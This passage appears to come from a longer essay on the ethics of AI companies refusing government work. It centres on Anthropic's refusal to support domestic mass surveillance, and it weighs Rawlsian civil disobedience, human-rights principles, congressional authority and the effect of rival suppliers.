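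John Rawls's account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is a useful guide in such cases. He defined it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually aimed at changing the law or government policy. He contrasted it with conscientious refusal, in which someone disobeys a direct order on grounds that need not be political. Anthropic's refusal was neither, because it broke no law and nobody had formally ordered it to supply anything. But Rawls's conditions for justified disobedience apply fairly well here. The injustice should be serious and clear, ordinary political appeals should have failed, and those who disobey should act openly and accept the legal consequences.

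Amodei acted openly and accepted that Anthropic might lose the contract. The company then sued over the further penalties. This is compatible with Rawls's conditions, since going to court is one of the ordinary appeals he had in mind. It is more doubtful whether the injustice was clear, because the department denied wanting to do mass surveillance at all.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a standard for companies that is not legally binding. Under them, a company should respect human rights over and above obeying national law, use its leverage over a partner that may violate those rights, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. Privacy is a recognised human right, so under the principles refusing to help with arbitrary mass surveillance is a company's responsibility rather than an act of heroism.

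They also expose a weakness in Anthropic's position. Its limit protects Americans, and Amodei said the company supports lawful foreign intelligence work, but a human right to privacy covers foreigners too. Christiano's principle gives the company a better defence, though it doesn't resolve a foreigner's objection to being watched. A government that watches its own citizens can intimidate the people who are supposed to control it, while watching foreigners doesn't threaten American elections in the same way.

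### Leaving it to Congress

Rozenshtein thought the real problem was that a defence secretary and a chief executive were setting the rules at all, whichever of them was right in the negotiation. Reasonable people disagree about how much automated surveillance is appropriate and whether autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce casualties, and Congress exists to settle such disagreements. It could restrict which AI systems the military may buy and specify what companies must or must not build into the systems they sell. Those rules would survive a change of supplier or president, whereas Anthropic's limits no longer applied once the department stopped using Claude.

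O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) goes further and would require congressional approval before the executive branch uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines several legislative proposals on military use of AI. Adam Conner calls Anthropic's stand admirable in *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (Center for American Progress, 2026), but he expects usage terms to fail against a government because a developer can see little of what happens on classified systems.

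Ball agreed that policy belongs in law but considered "passing a law" close to a joke in today's Washington. He observed that people who want something done soon now use whatever other means are available. His description seems accurate and explains why a company might write policy into a contract, but it doesn't show that this is a good way to govern.

The best way to reconcile these views is to treat a company's limit as a stopgap until Congress decides. If Congress debates AI surveillance of Americans and expressly permits it, the company may still decline to help, but it can no longer justify its refusal by saying that Congress hasn't decided. It would be a conscientious objector to a democratic decision, and would need a stronger argument that the decision violates people's rights.

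### What to ask about a refusal

These arguments suggest five things to ask. Three of them bear mainly on whether a refusal is justified.

The worse the use, the less it matters that the law permits it. A company has a better reason to act alone when courts and legislators can't or won't provide a remedy in time. If the company's limit is public, voters can argue about it and elect people to change the law. A limit that applies to only one buyer may be a grudge, but terms can reasonably vary between customers, as Anthropic's did, provided the company can explain why.

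Sacrifice and motive matter more for praise. A company that gives up a great deal shows that it is serious, but it can also ruin itself for a bad cause, so sacrifice alone can't justify a refusal. The simplest test of motive is whether a higher fee would have changed the company's answer.

| Refusal | How wrong is the use? | Cost to the refuser | Public and general? | Commercial motive? | Lawful remedy? | Judgement |
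|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance in a democracy | Seriously wrong, if carefully defined | High for Anthropic | Public, but covers only Americans | Some | Yes, but slow | Justified, and praiseworthy when costly |
| Lawful cyber defence | Not wrong | Usually the contract | Varies | Varies | None needed | Free, but hard to justify |
| Any use, at the price offered | Not wrong | The lost sale | Usually private | Yes | None needed | A private decision |
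| Helping an authoritarian state's repression | Often gravely wrong | Possibly the refuser's liberty | Often cannot be public | Seldom | Usually none | Justified, and often beyond duty |

#### Mass surveillance in a democracy

Whether a refusal is praiseworthy depends largely on what the company refuses to do. Patel conceded that "mass surveillance" is ambiguous, and Rozenshtein pointed out that intelligence agencies might need AI to analyse publicly available information to find genuine threats. A company can much more easily justify refusing to profile the whole population than refusing to look for a known terrorist group in public posts.

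Anthropic also had some commercial reasons to refuse, including publicity and its appeal to researchers. But it knew what Hegseth had threatened, and companies seldom risk billions of dollars for publicity. It deserves some credit, though less than if its leaders had been sure the courts would not help.

#### Lawful cyber defence

Suppose hackers are attacking a country's water companies, and the government asks a developer for a model that can find and repair the flaws the hackers are exploiting. The developer refuses because its staff dislike the administration. It is free to do so in most circumstances, but its refusal will harm people who need clean water and have done nothing wrong.

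How much blame a refusal deserves depends on what other models are available. If a rival's model is nearly as good, the refusal does little harm. If no other model can do the work, the developer is like a strong swimmer who watches someone drown. Most people think there is a duty to rescue when rescue is easy, and refusing would then be worse than an uncharitable private choice.

The developer has one respectable reason to hesitate. A model that finds flaws in order to repair them can usually also write exploits for an attack. That risk would justify offering a version that only repairs flaws, or keeping a record of the model's use, but not refusing to offer anything.

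#### Price

A developer that turns down a contract because it pays too little has made an ordinary business decision, which calls for neither praise nor blame. This changes in an emergency if the developer is the only supplier and raises its price because the government is desperate. Officials made roughly that complaint about the Lord Manufacturing Company in 1944.

A company may also present a dispute over price as a matter of principle. Outsiders can sometimes tell that it was bargaining, because it accepts the use it had called unconscionable once the offer improves.

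#### An authoritarian state

The democratic objection has little force where citizens have no equal say. An autocracy can still make acceptable requests, such as for help with flood forecasts. But when officials want help finding protesters, refusal is usually justified, and no court or legislature is likely to intervene.

The duty to refuse is also weakest in this case. Durov was rich and could leave the country. An engineer with a family in Beijing may face detention, and few people would blame her for giving in, even if they thought the work was wrong. Her refusal would therefore be supererogatory under Cowley's definition. A founder who defies the security services also puts employees at risk, and deserves less admiration for courage if the employees will be the ones who go to prison.

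Openness is a poor test of whether a refusal is praiseworthy. Rawls wrote about disobedience in a nearly just society, where a public appeal might persuade the majority. In an authoritarian state, a developer may do more good by declining with a quiet excuse, and such a refusal can be entirely admirable.

### If a rival supplies the same thing

A week before OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon, Rozenshtein predicted that if Anthropic held firm, the government would get unrestricted AI from someone else. Patel expected that by 2028 officials could use open models for mass surveillance even if every leading company refused.

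The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and probably work faster. Someone who counts only consequences will tell George to accept. Williams argued that this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, more than for what other people do. On that view, Anthropic had a reason not to build a surveillance system even if OpenAI would build the same one.

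This is a good but limited reason to refuse, because it protects the integrity of the people who refuse but does not help the people under surveillance. It is also weaker for a company than for George, since a company can replace the staff who object.

A refusal can still affect what the rival supplies. thezvi argued in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that OpenAI's agreement contained the kind of limits the department had said it could never accept. Wiblin noted that OpenAI obtained the same conditions for ending its contract. Anthropic's stand also made the issue public, which may have helped OpenAI's employees press for the later limit on domestic surveillance.

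Refusals can also encourage other refusals, which is what Patel meant by setting a norm. Suppose only three companies can sell a state a capability. One refuses, and each of the other two independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The chance that the state has no supplier is then 25% (0.5 × 0.5). If the first company's public stand raises each rival's chance of refusing to 70%, the state's chance of having no supplier rises to about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). These numbers are invented, and real rivals watch each other and want the contract. An open-weight model good enough for the job would reduce the state's chance of going without the capability to zero, so a united refusal could at most delay the state until such a model appeared.

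But a united refusal would also weaken the best reply to the democratic objection. While only Anthropic refuses, it can truthfully say that the government can buy elsewhere. If every capable company refused, the government would have no other supplier, and a few executives really would have overruled it for a time. They could then defend the refusal only by arguing that the use itself was wrong. They could argue strongly against building profiles of the whole population, but they would have almost no case for refusing to help defend a water system, and a legislature could reasonably compel one of the companies to help.
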